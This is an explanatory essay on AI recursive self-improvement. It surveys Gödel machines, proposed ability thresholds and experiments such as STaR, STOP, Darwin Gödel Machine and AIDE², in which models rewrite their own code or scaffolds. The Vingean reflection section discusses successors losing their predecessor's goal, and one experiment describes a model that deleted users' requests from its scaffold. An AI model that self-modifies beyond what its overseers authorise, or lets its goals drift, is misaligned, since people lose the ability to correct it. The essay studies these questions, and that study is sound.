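Schmidhuber designed an agent, called a Gödel machine, that tests changes to itself and never accepts a bad one. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides what to rewrite. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code and goal, and what is known about its surroundings. While one part of the program works on the machine's task, another searches for a proof that switching to some new program would achieve more of the goal than continuing to search. When the machine finds such a proof, it switches.

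In the table's terms, no bad changes pass as long as the axioms are true, but hardly any good ones pass either. A programmer can sometimes prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results in fewer steps, whereas nobody can prove that a new way of training a neural network will produce a better scientist. If the machine could find proofs for one good change in a thousand, the agent in the example would need 100,000 proposals to gain 1%.

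Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that improvement is undecidable in general, which means that no program, however sophisticated, can correctly judge every proposed change. The result builds on Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever.

No program can correctly judge whether any proposed change to an agent is an improvement. Suppose one could. For any program X, we could propose replacing the agent with one that first runs X and then, if X finishes, does the agent's job slightly better than before. This replacement is an improvement if X finishes, but if X runs forever, it never gets to the agent's job. Judging the replacement would therefore reveal whether X finishes, and Turing showed that no program can determine that for every X.

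Although the result rules out a judge that is right about every change, an agent can still improve itself using one that is right about enough of them. For example, it could reject any replacement that takes more than an hour to produce an answer, and lose only the improvements that need longer. Zhang and colleagues find that practical self-improving systems rely on statistical estimates or outside benchmarks instead of the Gödel machine's proofs. These systems can make progress, but they can also make the mistakes in the table.

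### Trusting a successor

An agent that builds a successor also has to consider what the successor will do. If the agent could predict every move of a better chess player, it could play just as well by making those moves itself. It can't predict a more capable successor's actions in detail, so it has to trust the successor for more general reasons. Researchers at MIRI call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vinge, who had found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much cleverer than himself.

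It is sometimes possible to predict that a system will succeed without predicting its individual actions. People who play AlphaZero can expect to lose even though they can't predict its next move, because they know its goal and have seen its results. A successor with wider abilities is harder to judge, because it could pass every test of ability and still pursue a different goal from the agent that built it.

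In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle for an agent that acts only on what it can prove and wants to build a successor that does the same. The agent can't foresee which theorems the successor will prove, so it needs to prove that all of them will be true. But a 1955 theorem by Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. The agent could prove this about a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

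An agent could get past this obstacle by accepting high probability instead of proof, but the risk would accumulate with each successor. If each successor had a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's goal, the goal would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. Smaller steps make each successor easier to judge but require more successors.

An agent that didn't care what its successors wanted could improve faster, because it wouldn't have to make sure they shared its goal. Its successors might keep getting more capable even as their goals changed, unless one of them lost interest in improving itself.

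## Is there a minimum ability below which self-improvement dies out?

Several people have proposed a minimum requirement for self-improvement, but they disagree about what it is. If it is a certain level of intelligence, a weak agent may never get started, but a very stupid agent could meet some of the other proposed requirements.

### Turing's atomic pile

In the 1950 paper that proposed the child machine, Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile sets off a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a small proportion were "supercritical", so that one idea may lead to a whole theory. He considered animals' minds clearly subcritical, and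 asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

If each idea leads to less than one new idea on average, the expected total number of ideas is finite. Once the average reaches one, the expected total has no limit, but a chain of ideas can still die out by chance even when the average is above one. If the number of new ideas varies at random around an average of 1.1, about 82% of chains die out, mostly within a few steps. One failed attempt at self-improvement would therefore be poor evidence that an agent was below such a threshold.

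Turing's threshold concerns how many ideas a mind has, and having ideas doesn't necessarily make a mind better at having them. A crank who fills notebooks with worthless theories would count as supercritical. Turing didn't claim that the comparison proved anything, and described it as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

### Von Neumann's critical complexity

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design early electronic computers, discussed a different threshold in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. It seemed obvious to him that machines could only make simpler machines. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it as well as assembly instructions. But it seemed just as obvious that living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and that over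 many generations their descendants have become more complicated.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He used "complexity" to mean the ability to do difficult things, and admitted that nobody knew how to measure it. He used the number of parts as a crude substitute and guessed that the minimum was in the millions.

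To show that a machine could at least copy itself, he described one with a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape. The constructor builds any machine that a tape describes, and the copier duplicates tapes. The machine's own tape describes the constructor, copier and controller. The controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. It then has the constructor follow one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller, attaches the other copy to them, and releases the offspring.

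This works because the constructor follows the tape as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't have to describe itself, which would require a description of that description, and so on for ever. Cells use DNA in both ways, although biologists didn't discover its structure until more than three years after the lectures.

Self-improvement requires more than copying. Von Neumann imagined adding a description of an extra device to the tape, so that the offspring would be built with that device. A random change to that description would give the offspring a different device, which they would pass on. A change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller would usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. But the machine has no way to judge whether a new device is better than the old one. Without natural selection or some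 other test, the changes would accumulate at random, and most would do harm. Von Neumann thought the question of whether machines could evolve into more efficient ones needed a clearer definition of efficiency.

Copying also needs much less complexity than he guessed. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton designed a pattern of 86 cells on a simulated grid that copies itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that such patterns can be so simple because they can't build anything else.

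Bacteria reproduce and evolve, so they are above von Neumann's threshold despite having little or no intelligence. Life on Earth began with single cells and took more than three billion years to produce people. This threshold therefore wouldn't stop a weak agent, but crossing it doesn't make improvement rapid.

### Enough ability to keep learning

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is a level of learning ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. He was reasoning by analogy with universality in computing. A computer with a few basic operations can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. More operations would make it faster but wouldn't let it compute anything new.

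He gave several reasons to doubt it. Many animals learn, but each species has a ceiling, and chimpanzees would never create even a chimpanzee-level AI however long they worked on it. People learn fastest in childhood, in fairly fixed phases, and don't keep getting smarter at an accelerating rate. Self-improving programs had always stalled. He also argued on theoretical grounds that a system has to make assumptions about what it will find in order to learn quickly, and that those assumptions make other things harder for it to learn. A system that assumed nothing would learn too slowly to be useful.

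For Hall, the scientific community was the strongest evidence for universality. Individual scientists forget things, grow old and get stuck in their ways, but others with different assumptions can carry on. He saw no upper limit on what science can learn in the long run. Since a machine with human-level intelligence could imitate a scientist, enough such machines could imitate the whole community.

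He suggested that the average person might be just below the threshold. He wrote that research scientists need an IQ of about 140, and that about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. Perhaps a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially.

These figures are weak evidence for a threshold. Hall took the IQ requirement from a web page, and only about one person in 260 scores 140 or more, too few to supply his 1%. Whether people become scientists also depends on their schooling, interests and money. The success of science depends partly on libraries, instruments and other people's corrections, so we can't infer from it how able each scientist has to be.

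Hall's distinction between speed and ability is more useful. A human-level mind running a thousand times faster could read a book in a second and take a university course in ten minutes. It could make discoveries that the original mind was merely too slow to make, but not ones that the original couldn't make in any amount of time.

Hall also observed that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life if searching for improvements simply became harder as organisms became more complex. It didn't, so something must have kept making the search easier. He thought programmers might be able to use the same technique if they could find it. Evolution has no intelligence, so its continued progress can't have depended on a designer with some minimum level of intelligence.

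### A program with its own description

Zhang and colleagues look for an AI equivalent of von Neumann's threshold and propose introspection, meaning a program's ability to simulate its own operation. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it has a usable description of itself.

It isn't obvious that a program can contain a complete description of itself, since the description makes the program longer and then needs describing too. The solution resembles von Neumann's tape. Consider this instruction:

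> Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the line's instruction, using the words in quotation marks, will write out the whole line again. A quine is a program that prints its own code in this way.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, now known as his second recursion theorem. He showed that for any mechanical procedure *f* that turns one program into another and always finishes, there is a program *e* that does exactly what the program *f*(*e*) does. A programmer can therefore write a program that obtains its own code and then applies any computable procedure to it.

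Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a self-improving program:

1. They start with a procedure that simulates any program for a limited number of steps. Without the limit, the simulation might never finish, and Kleene's theorem wouldn't apply.
2. They apply the theorem, which gives them a program that simulates itself.
3. They add an evaluator, which scores the simulation, and a modifier, which edits the code according to the score. The theorem now gives them a program that produces an edited version of itself.
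4. They run the new version, which edits itself in turn.

The program can even replace the part of itself that does the editing. It stores the replacement as data, switches control to it, and overwrites the old part once that part has stopped running.

They prove that such programs exist and that one can turn into any other program through a finite series of edits. They also prove a partial converse, that any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite every part of itself must contain a description of itself and something that can read it.

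Neither result guarantees improvement. In one of the constructions, the program replaces part of its code with every possible string in order and accepts each one, much like the exhaustive search that Yampolskiy called infeasible. Whether a program gets better depends on its evaluator, and the theorems can hold even when the evaluator is poor.

The threshold is still a conjecture. A program may need a description of itself to rewrite all its parts, but it might improve for a long time while leaving some of them unchanged. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without one, although it couldn't change its learning method.

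The theorems also don't establish whether today's language models are below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues judge that the models have only partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves, but the evidence they review is mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour, but a study of 21 models found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues also note that a model has far too many internal settings to read at once, and that nobody has established that deployed models can inspect or change them.

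If the conjecture is right, it may rule out self-improvement more firmly for intelligent people than for unintelligent programs. Einstein couldn't read a description of his own brain, whereas a very simple program can carry a complete copy of its code. A language model might not need a list of its billions of parameters either. The code and data that produced them could be a more useful description, just as a genome guides the growth of a brain without listing its connections. A weak agent would still have to understand the description well enough to make a useful change.

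The thresholds therefore divide agents in quite different ways:

| Proposal | What the agent needs enough of | What is probably above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | New ideas from each idea | A minority of people |
| Von Neumann | Complexity | Bacteria |
| Hall | General learning ability | The scientific community |
| Zhang and colleagues | Access to its own description | Some specially written programs |

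### Humans and chimpanzees

The closest thing to a natural test of these ideas is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have the same basic parts. Hall put the world's chimpanzee population at about 100,000, and calculated that humans have that many babies in about eight hours. Humans have also been to the Moon. He concluded that our ancestors must have crossed some mental threshold.

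Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation. If intelligence rose slowly and civilisation began soon after a species became intelligent enough to start one, that species would be only just above the minimum. On this view, an agent could be much more intelligent than us, but one slightly less intelligent than us might make no progress.

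The timing partly fits. Modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago, which is quick by the standards of evolution. But they have spent about 96% of their existence without farms, cities or writing, so a brain like ours was evidently not enough by itself to produce them.

Bostrom's minimum is also for a civilisation, and the minimum for an individual who wants to redesign a mind could be much higher or lower. Yudkowsky thought that the level at which an AI would certainly improve itself to superintelligence was not very far above human level, and might be below it. His example of a mind that could do this was von Neumann, if he could think at high speed, read his own source code and experiment on copies of himself. He thought that people noticeably less clever than von Neumann might manage it too, but was less sure.

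Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and now funds research on AI risk, discussed this with Yudkowsky in 2021. Tallinn saw no reason to rule out a very sharp threshold, but remarked that it can only be so sharp, since the human genome ended up right on it. One way to understand this is that people differ a good deal in ability, so if being slightly above the threshold were enough for an explosive rise, some exceptionally clever person should already have had one.

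This argument works better for people than for AI. Von Neumann might have been far more intelligent than self-improvement requires, but he couldn't edit or copy his brain. Software could therefore have a sharp threshold for self-improvement that doesn't show up in human history.

#### One missing ability

*The Curve of Capability*, a forum essay from around 2010, explains the difference without a general threshold. Chimpanzees have excellent perception, movement and social reasoning, but lack symbolic intelligence, the ability to use language and other systems of symbols. Even chimpanzees trained in sign language were worse at parsing sentences than a text adventure game on a 1980s home computer. When our ancestors gained this ability, all their other abilities became much more useful.

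Hall found some support for a difference of this kind in Neanderthals. Their brains were about 10% larger than ours, but he wrote that their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. So brain size alone can't be the threshold. But archaeologists have since found more variety in Neanderthal behaviour, and Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, which would have slowed innovation whatever their abilities.

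The essay concludes that AI can't make a similar jump, because researchers have worked on every promising ability and left none far behind. That is less convincing now that Claude has proved much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing goals. If one missing ability is holding back an otherwise highly developed system, adding it could produce the kind of jump the essay attributes to our ancestors. An agent that was poor at everything would gain much less from adding a single ability.

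#### Culture

Perhaps the important difference is that humans learn so much from one another. The economist Robin Hanson, among others, gives culture most of the credit. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantities and causes, but about twice as well on tests of social learning and communication.

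Adults also depend heavily on knowledge they couldn't work out for themselves. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills died in the Australian interior, weakened partly by living on a local plant they hadn't prepared properly. The Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare it, and looked after John King, the one member of the group who survived. Burke and Wills were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they hadn't grown up being taught how to prepare the plant.

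Culture also has a threshold, because a group builds up knowledge only if it learns new things faster than it forgets old ones. A weak AI seems well placed to meet it, since it can store everything and start with much of what people have written down, but an individual still needs some ability to use what others know. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and she learned to say only about four words. If human progress came mostly from culture, the minimum for an individual is the ability to learn from others, which is probably much lower than the ability to make discoveries alone.

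#### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano gave another explanation in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Evolution selected chimpanzees that survived and left offspring, and being good at technology, science or building up culture hardly affected either. Small changes could therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology long before any such change occurred. Once technology did affect survival, the ability could improve quickly.

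Engineers, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage, so they should find the easy improvements early and make smoother progress. But they can miss improvements in abilities they don't measure. For example, before companies started training AI to do research, they might have overlooked a simple change that would have made it much better at research. This is a reason to expect occasional jumps in AI ability, but it doesn't imply that self-improvement requires a minimum level of intelligence.

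These explanations are compatible. Our ancestors may have gained an ability that let them learn from one another, and evolution then began to favour those who were good at it. The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that some small changes have enormous effects, but weak evidence that an agent slightly less intelligent than a human can't improve itself.

### Help that comes before any threshold

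Also in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised Yudkowsky for spending so much time on recursive self-improvement. Soares and Bensinger replied in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022) that it had been important mainly as an argument against the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that computers would keep improving at the same rate even after AI could contribute to AI research. Self-improvement was a reason to expect progress to speed up. In their view, the important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would soon far surpass humans, whether or not it began as a seed AI that understood its own code.

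Christiano replied that their view still seemed to depend on a critical point. As he described their view, an early AI improves some parts of its design, then runs into diminishing returns because people have to do the rest. At some point, perhaps after a single innovation, each improvement starts to produce more than one further improvement, and progress accelerates without human effort.

Christiano expected research to speed up much more gradually. He saw no reason for AI to become good at AI research long before it became good at other jobs. He guessed that AI would surpass people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research, though he admitted he had made up the numbers. Even an AI that writes mediocre code can save engineers some time, so it can speed up research long before it can do the research alone.

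So far, events look more like Christiano's account, because Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding before it could direct the research. Hall had expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers.

Soares conceded to Christiano that he and Yudkowsky had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as the one humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. He still expected AI to cross some threshold of that kind, whether or not it improved itself first. Another participant pointed out that humans began doing all the modern sciences within a few centuries, without evolving separate abilities for astrophysics and biochemistry, so an AI that became able to do one science properly might become able to do many at once.

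An AI that gives only partial help needs no minimum ability if it belongs to a capable laboratory, but Christiano's argument doesn't extend to an AI that has to do everything itself. Mediocre code speeds up research because a competent engineer decides what the code is for, fixes it and throws away the worst of it. The same AI working alone might produce only a pile of mediocre code.

A threshold could still exist in the laboratory's research as a whole. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) locates this threshold in the strength of the feedback loop, and points out that rapid progress does not by itself show that the loop has crossed it. Progress can also be rapid because a company is hiring more people and buying more computers.

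### If intelligence is hard to increase

A writer on LessWrong has proposed the "hard intelligence hypothesis", that extra effort produces less and less extra intelligence. In the writer's example, each AI in a series designs the next. An early step adds 50 points of intelligence in a month, while a later one adds 20 points in six months, so progress is fifteen times slower at the later step.

*The Curve of Capability* gives some evidence for diminishing returns. Its writer added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer, and about twenty years later added 2,048 megabytes to another. The upgrades felt about equally useful, because each doubled the memory. Chess programs similarly gain roughly the same number of Elo points from each doubling of computing power. Engineers use computers to design better chips, but each generation of chips has needed about twice as much computing to design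 as the last. Better tools and harder problems roughly cancelled out, so progress stayed steady.

A commenter objected that a better method can achieve far more than extra computing power. In 1977 mathematicians published a 129-digit number and challenged people to find its two prime factors. The estimated time was quadrillions of years, but a team succeeded in 1994, largely because people had discovered faster methods. An agent that found such improvements might not be limited to one doubling after another, though it took excellent mathematicians to find these.

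The hypothesis also allows more growth than its illustration suggests. If returns are sublinear, as the hypothesis holds, doubling an agent's intelligence less than doubles the gain it can make, but the gain could still increase. Suppose an agent starts at 100 points, gains 10 points a month, and its monthly gain rises with the square root of its score. At 400 points, it would gain 20 points a month. Its first doubling would take about 8 months, the second 12, the third 17 and the fourth 23. Growth would slow in percentage terms, but the agent would reach 1,600 points after five years.

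For the gains to shrink from 50 points to 20, returns would have to fall outright as intelligence rose. That claim is much stronger than the original hypothesis, which the writer already describes as an intuition they can't prove. The claim also assumes a scale on which equal numbers of points represent equal amounts of intelligence, and nobody has such a scale.

If improvements get harder as intelligence rises, a rapid rise to superintelligence is less likely, but that isn't a reason to expect a minimum starting ability. A weak agent should make its fastest progress early, when improvements are easiest, and slow down later. Improvement could also be hard for both very weak and very strong agents, because the weak ones can't recognise the easy changes and the strong ones have already made them.

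### Tools, records and helpers

An agent that would be below a threshold alone may be above it with help. Similarly, a change in surroundings can make a subcritical ball of plutonium supercritical, even though the plutonium itself stays the same. In August 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium at Los Alamos, and the bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into it. When he accidentally dropped a brick on top, the ball immediately became supercritical.

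Von Neumann made a similar point about his machine, whose constructor, copier and controller can reproduce together but not separately. So a system may be above a threshold even if each of its parts is below it.

A good test may be the most useful tool. In the earlier example of an agent with 1,000 ideas for changing itself, a better test turned a loss of ability into a gain from the same ideas. Giving the agent that test would have moved it across a threshold without making it more intelligent. Yudkowsky likewise thought that an AI might begin to improve rapidly while it was "in some sense dumber than human" if its parts were easier to test separately than a human's.

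Records keep an agent from making the same discovery twice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an AI could keep a file about its own abilities and failures, which would partly make up for its inability to inspect itself. They warn that such a file would always be incomplete. An agent that relied on it could improve everything in the file while damaging something the file left out.

The agent may need outside help to keep improving. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes AI researcher Tom Schaul's argument that a closed system can master any ability if it has informative feedback about the right goal, broad enough experience and enough capacity. But an agent may have no reliable internal source of such feedback. The survey also describes Hector Zenil's result that language models can't improve without limit by training on their own output, unless they keep receiving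 outside information or build explicit symbolic models. Experiments and conversations with people could supply outside information.

The agent still has to be able to use the help. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small model often changed correct answers into wrong ones when it revised its work, and calls this a "capability threshold". But other researchers have improved models that were only slightly larger, so the minimum ability seems to depend on the task and the method.

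It can also be hard to tell whether a weak agent with capable helpers is contributing anything. One way to find out is to replace the agent with something simpler, such as a program that suggests changes at random, with the same tools, records and helpers. If the system improves just as quickly, the agent was contributing nothing. If improvement stops, the agent was necessary, even though it couldn't have succeeded alone.

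With help, a weak agent can therefore be above a threshold it would otherwise miss, at least for a while. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that gains over a few generations don't show that acceleration will continue. For it to continue, the help has to remain useful as the agent improves. Some kinds of help become less useful, as a spelling checker does when someone learns to spell.

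## What has happened when AI systems were set to improve themselves?

Since 2022, researchers have put language models into self-improvement loops and measured the results. Some loops retrain the model, while others rewrite the scaffold around it and leave the model unchanged. A few recent experiments give AI systems whole pieces of AI research to do. Several researchers have run a weaker and a stronger model through the same loop, and these comparisons are the closest thing we have to a direct test of whether a weak agent can start improving itself.

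### Learning from its own successes

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on its own reasoning. They used GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave it a few worked examples and thousands of questions with known answers, then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning for each question and gives an answer.
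2. When the answer is wrong, a program shows the model the right one and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
3. The program keeps only the reasoning that ended in a right answer.
4. It trains a fresh copy of the original model on that reasoning, and the copy starts the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five choices per question, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. A model thirty times larger, trained to give the answers directly, scored 73%. GPT-J got under 1% of two-digit additions right at the start and 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% right on sums of up to five digits. On school maths problems, it improved only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

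GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on addition. The method learns from correct answers, so the first model needs to get some right, and Zelikman and colleagues conclude that it has to do better than chance. Lucky guesses don't help, because the program would keep the bad reasoning behind them. This would happen often on yes-or-no questions, where half of all guesses are right.

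The researchers ran the loop until GPT-J's progress also levelled off. The model generated the reasoning, but the loop relied on answers supplied by people to test it.

### A program that improves programs

A year later, in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) kept the model fixed and let it rewrite the program that used it. The starting program, called the improver, takes a piece of code and a way to score it, prompts the model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself code, they could run it on itself. They scored each improver by how well it improved solutions to a puzzle, which was to find a hidden rule in ten-bit strings from examples, some of which were wrong.

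With GPT-4, the average score rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 wrote improvers that kept several good solutions instead of one, or tried bolder changes when progress stopped. One of these improvers also beat the original on five other problems. The score rose from 21% to 75% on one of them, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on another.

With GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only three of 25 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 mostly had reasonable ideas but implemented them too simply or incorrectly. One of its strategies replaced bits of text at random, which did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the longer improver. Scores also fell with Mixtral, an open model, but more slowly, because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

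With the original improver, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 (65% to 61%), mainly because GPT-4 wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time. Yet GPT-3.5 was much worse at improving the improver. If this kind of loop requires a minimum ability, we can't tell from a model's score on the task whether the model has it.

### Rewriting the whole scaffold

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a programming test. The experiment began with a simple coding agent, a fixed language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 iterations, a program picked an agent from an archive. That agent read the records of its own test results, chose a feature to add and wrote it into its own code. The new agent then took the test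 and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

The program favours agents with high scores, but it can pick any agent in the archive, so a change that lowers the score at first may still lead to something useful. The best agent's line of descent included two such drops. Among other things, the agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

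The language model, the test, the archive and the rule for picking agents never changed. In a comparison run, Zhang and colleagues also had the original agent modify all the others. Scores in that run rose early but soon levelled off. This is fairly good evidence that the improved agents were better at making further changes, at least when both the task and the changes were programming.

The scores that guide such a search exaggerate the gains, because picking the highest scorer out of dozens of agents partly selects for luck. On the 50 Polyglot programming tasks used to compare agents, the best agent scored 38%, up from 14%. On the full set of tasks it scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%, a gain about a third smaller.

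The Darwin Gödel Machine used human-written instructions, suited to programming, to decide what to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite those instructions too. The new system did about as well as the old one in programming. Its score at designing rewards for training a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372, while the original system made no progress on that task. Its score at predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0% to 71%, but it started at zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

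Some of the agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. When the researchers moved these agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems, the agents produced much better graders within 50 attempts, whereas the original agent produced little or no improvement. This looks like Good's learning of type II. But the model and the test stayed fixed here as well, and Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown that progress speeds up.

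*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, a paper that reviews 31 systems of this kind, describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has a different way of choosing which agent to modify. It ranks each agent by how well all its descendants have done. This measure seems sensible because in STOP, the better puzzle solver was the worse improver.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the agent compare its attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at one task with another agent's, instead of studying one failure at a time. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that is modest by 2026 standards, the agent's Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. That is above the score of GPT-5, which they estimate to be about 117 times larger than Qwen. Zelikman and colleagues thought in 2023 that STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open model then available, so a finding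 about which models are too weak can go out of date within three years.

None of these results establishes that an improved agent is better at improving agents than the version people wrote. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to test this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work for Weco AI, which makes the agent they tested. Their system, AIDE², used Weco's commercial agent to propose changes to a stripped-down research agent. In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The stripped-down agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by the commercial agent, which people had spent two years developing.

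In that run, a strong agent rewrote a weaker one. The researchers then had the agent from step 47 do the rewriting and compared it with the commercial agent in the same role. Each did three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step 47 agent and 0.782 with the commercial agent, but three runs each are too few to tell which is the better improver. The researchers didn't test the stripped-down agent as an improver, so we can't tell how much better at improving agents the system had become since it started.

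| System | Test | First agent | Best later agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench (fixing real software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |
| AIDE² | Weco's AI research tasks | 0.703 | 0.778 |

### Which models gain most from a new scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold for SWE-bench helped some models much more than others. It raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23% with the basic scaffold to 33%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19% to 59.5%. The starting score was again a poor guide to how much a model would gain. But the scaffold may have suited Claude because an earlier Claude model wrote it.

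A fairer comparison lets each model write its own scaffold. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), models read 60 records of their work in five fields and then rewrote their scaffolds, with no check on whether the changes helped. In each family of models, the stronger model gained more.

One of the weaker models, GPT-5.6 Luna, finished 9.23 points below its starting score. It had shortened the history that the scaffold kept of each task, which deleted information it needed. Its attempts then got longer because it had to look things up again. Luna attributed the extra length to useless repetition and cut the history further. In tasks that involved a user, the scaffold deleted the user's requests, and Luna kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. A test after the first cut would probably have caught the mistake.

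*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) compares seven models on three benchmarks, treating writing updates to a scaffold and using them as separate abilities. Weak and strong models wrote about equally useful updates. Mid-level models gained the most from using them, because the strongest had less room to improve and the weakest often failed to call up the new instructions or didn't follow them. A weak agent could therefore write useful updates for itself but fail to benefit from them.

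The two papers reach different conclusions about whether weak models can write good updates. Luna's task was harder because a change that helped in one field could hurt performance in the other four, which may explain much of the difference. Both papers report that weak models benefit little from the process.

### Making up its own problems

STaR needed thousands of questions from people. A model that could write its own questions wouldn't run out of them, but it would still need the right answers.

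Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, got round this by using computer code. One model writes short programs, then tries to work out a program's output from its input, or an input from the output. Running the program shows whether the answer is right. The model is rewarded for solving problems and also for setting problems that it solves only some of the time, which discourages trivial or impossible ones. The researchers used no problems written by people, but their models had already been trained on a great deal of human text and code.

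In one experiment, researchers set models of three sizes to improve themselves. On separate tests of programming and mathematics, the model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion model gained 10.2, and the 14-billion model gained 13.2. On the kind of problem used in training, the smallest model levelled off while the other two were still improving. The models that started out stronger therefore gained more and kept improving for longer.

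In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model without even a computer to check its answers. One copy of the model set maths problems, another solved each of them several times, and the model learned from the most common answer as if it were correct. Scores rose at first, but as the problems got harder, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

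*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* found a similar limit with puzzles in which some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters could train itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people. It couldn't generate good enough training material to progress to puzzles with six to eight people unless someone gave it the right answers. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results they would have got with the right answers.

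### Recognising a good answer

All these loops depend on how much better a model's answers are after a test removes the worst ones. When the model does the testing itself, researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. As with the agent that had 1,000 ideas for changing itself, the outcome depends on how many of the candidates are good and how well the test separates them from the bad ones.

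Suppose a strong model gets 60% of questions right and, when it checks its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, it keeps 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. About 82% of the answers it keeps are right, compared with 60% of all its answers, so it can learn from them. A weak model might get 10% of questions right and accept 60% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Only about 12% of the answers it keeps would be right, and training on them would teach it almost nothing new.

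Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in several families of models in *Mind the Gap*. As a share of the room left for improvement, the gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used to train the model. This is a good explanation of why stronger models tend to gain more from these loops, since they have more right answers to find and are better at finding them.

Some tasks don't have this gap. A model that can't give a minor politician's date of birth, for example, usually can't recognise the right date either. Song and colleagues found little or no gap on factual questions of this kind.

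They also found that repeating the process closed the gap within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. Once a model has trained on the answers it prefers, it mostly produces answers it prefers, so it finds little difference in quality between them. When a model judges its own answers, then, starting with a stronger model seems to give a bigger gain without making the loop last much longer.

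### Loops that stall or go backwards

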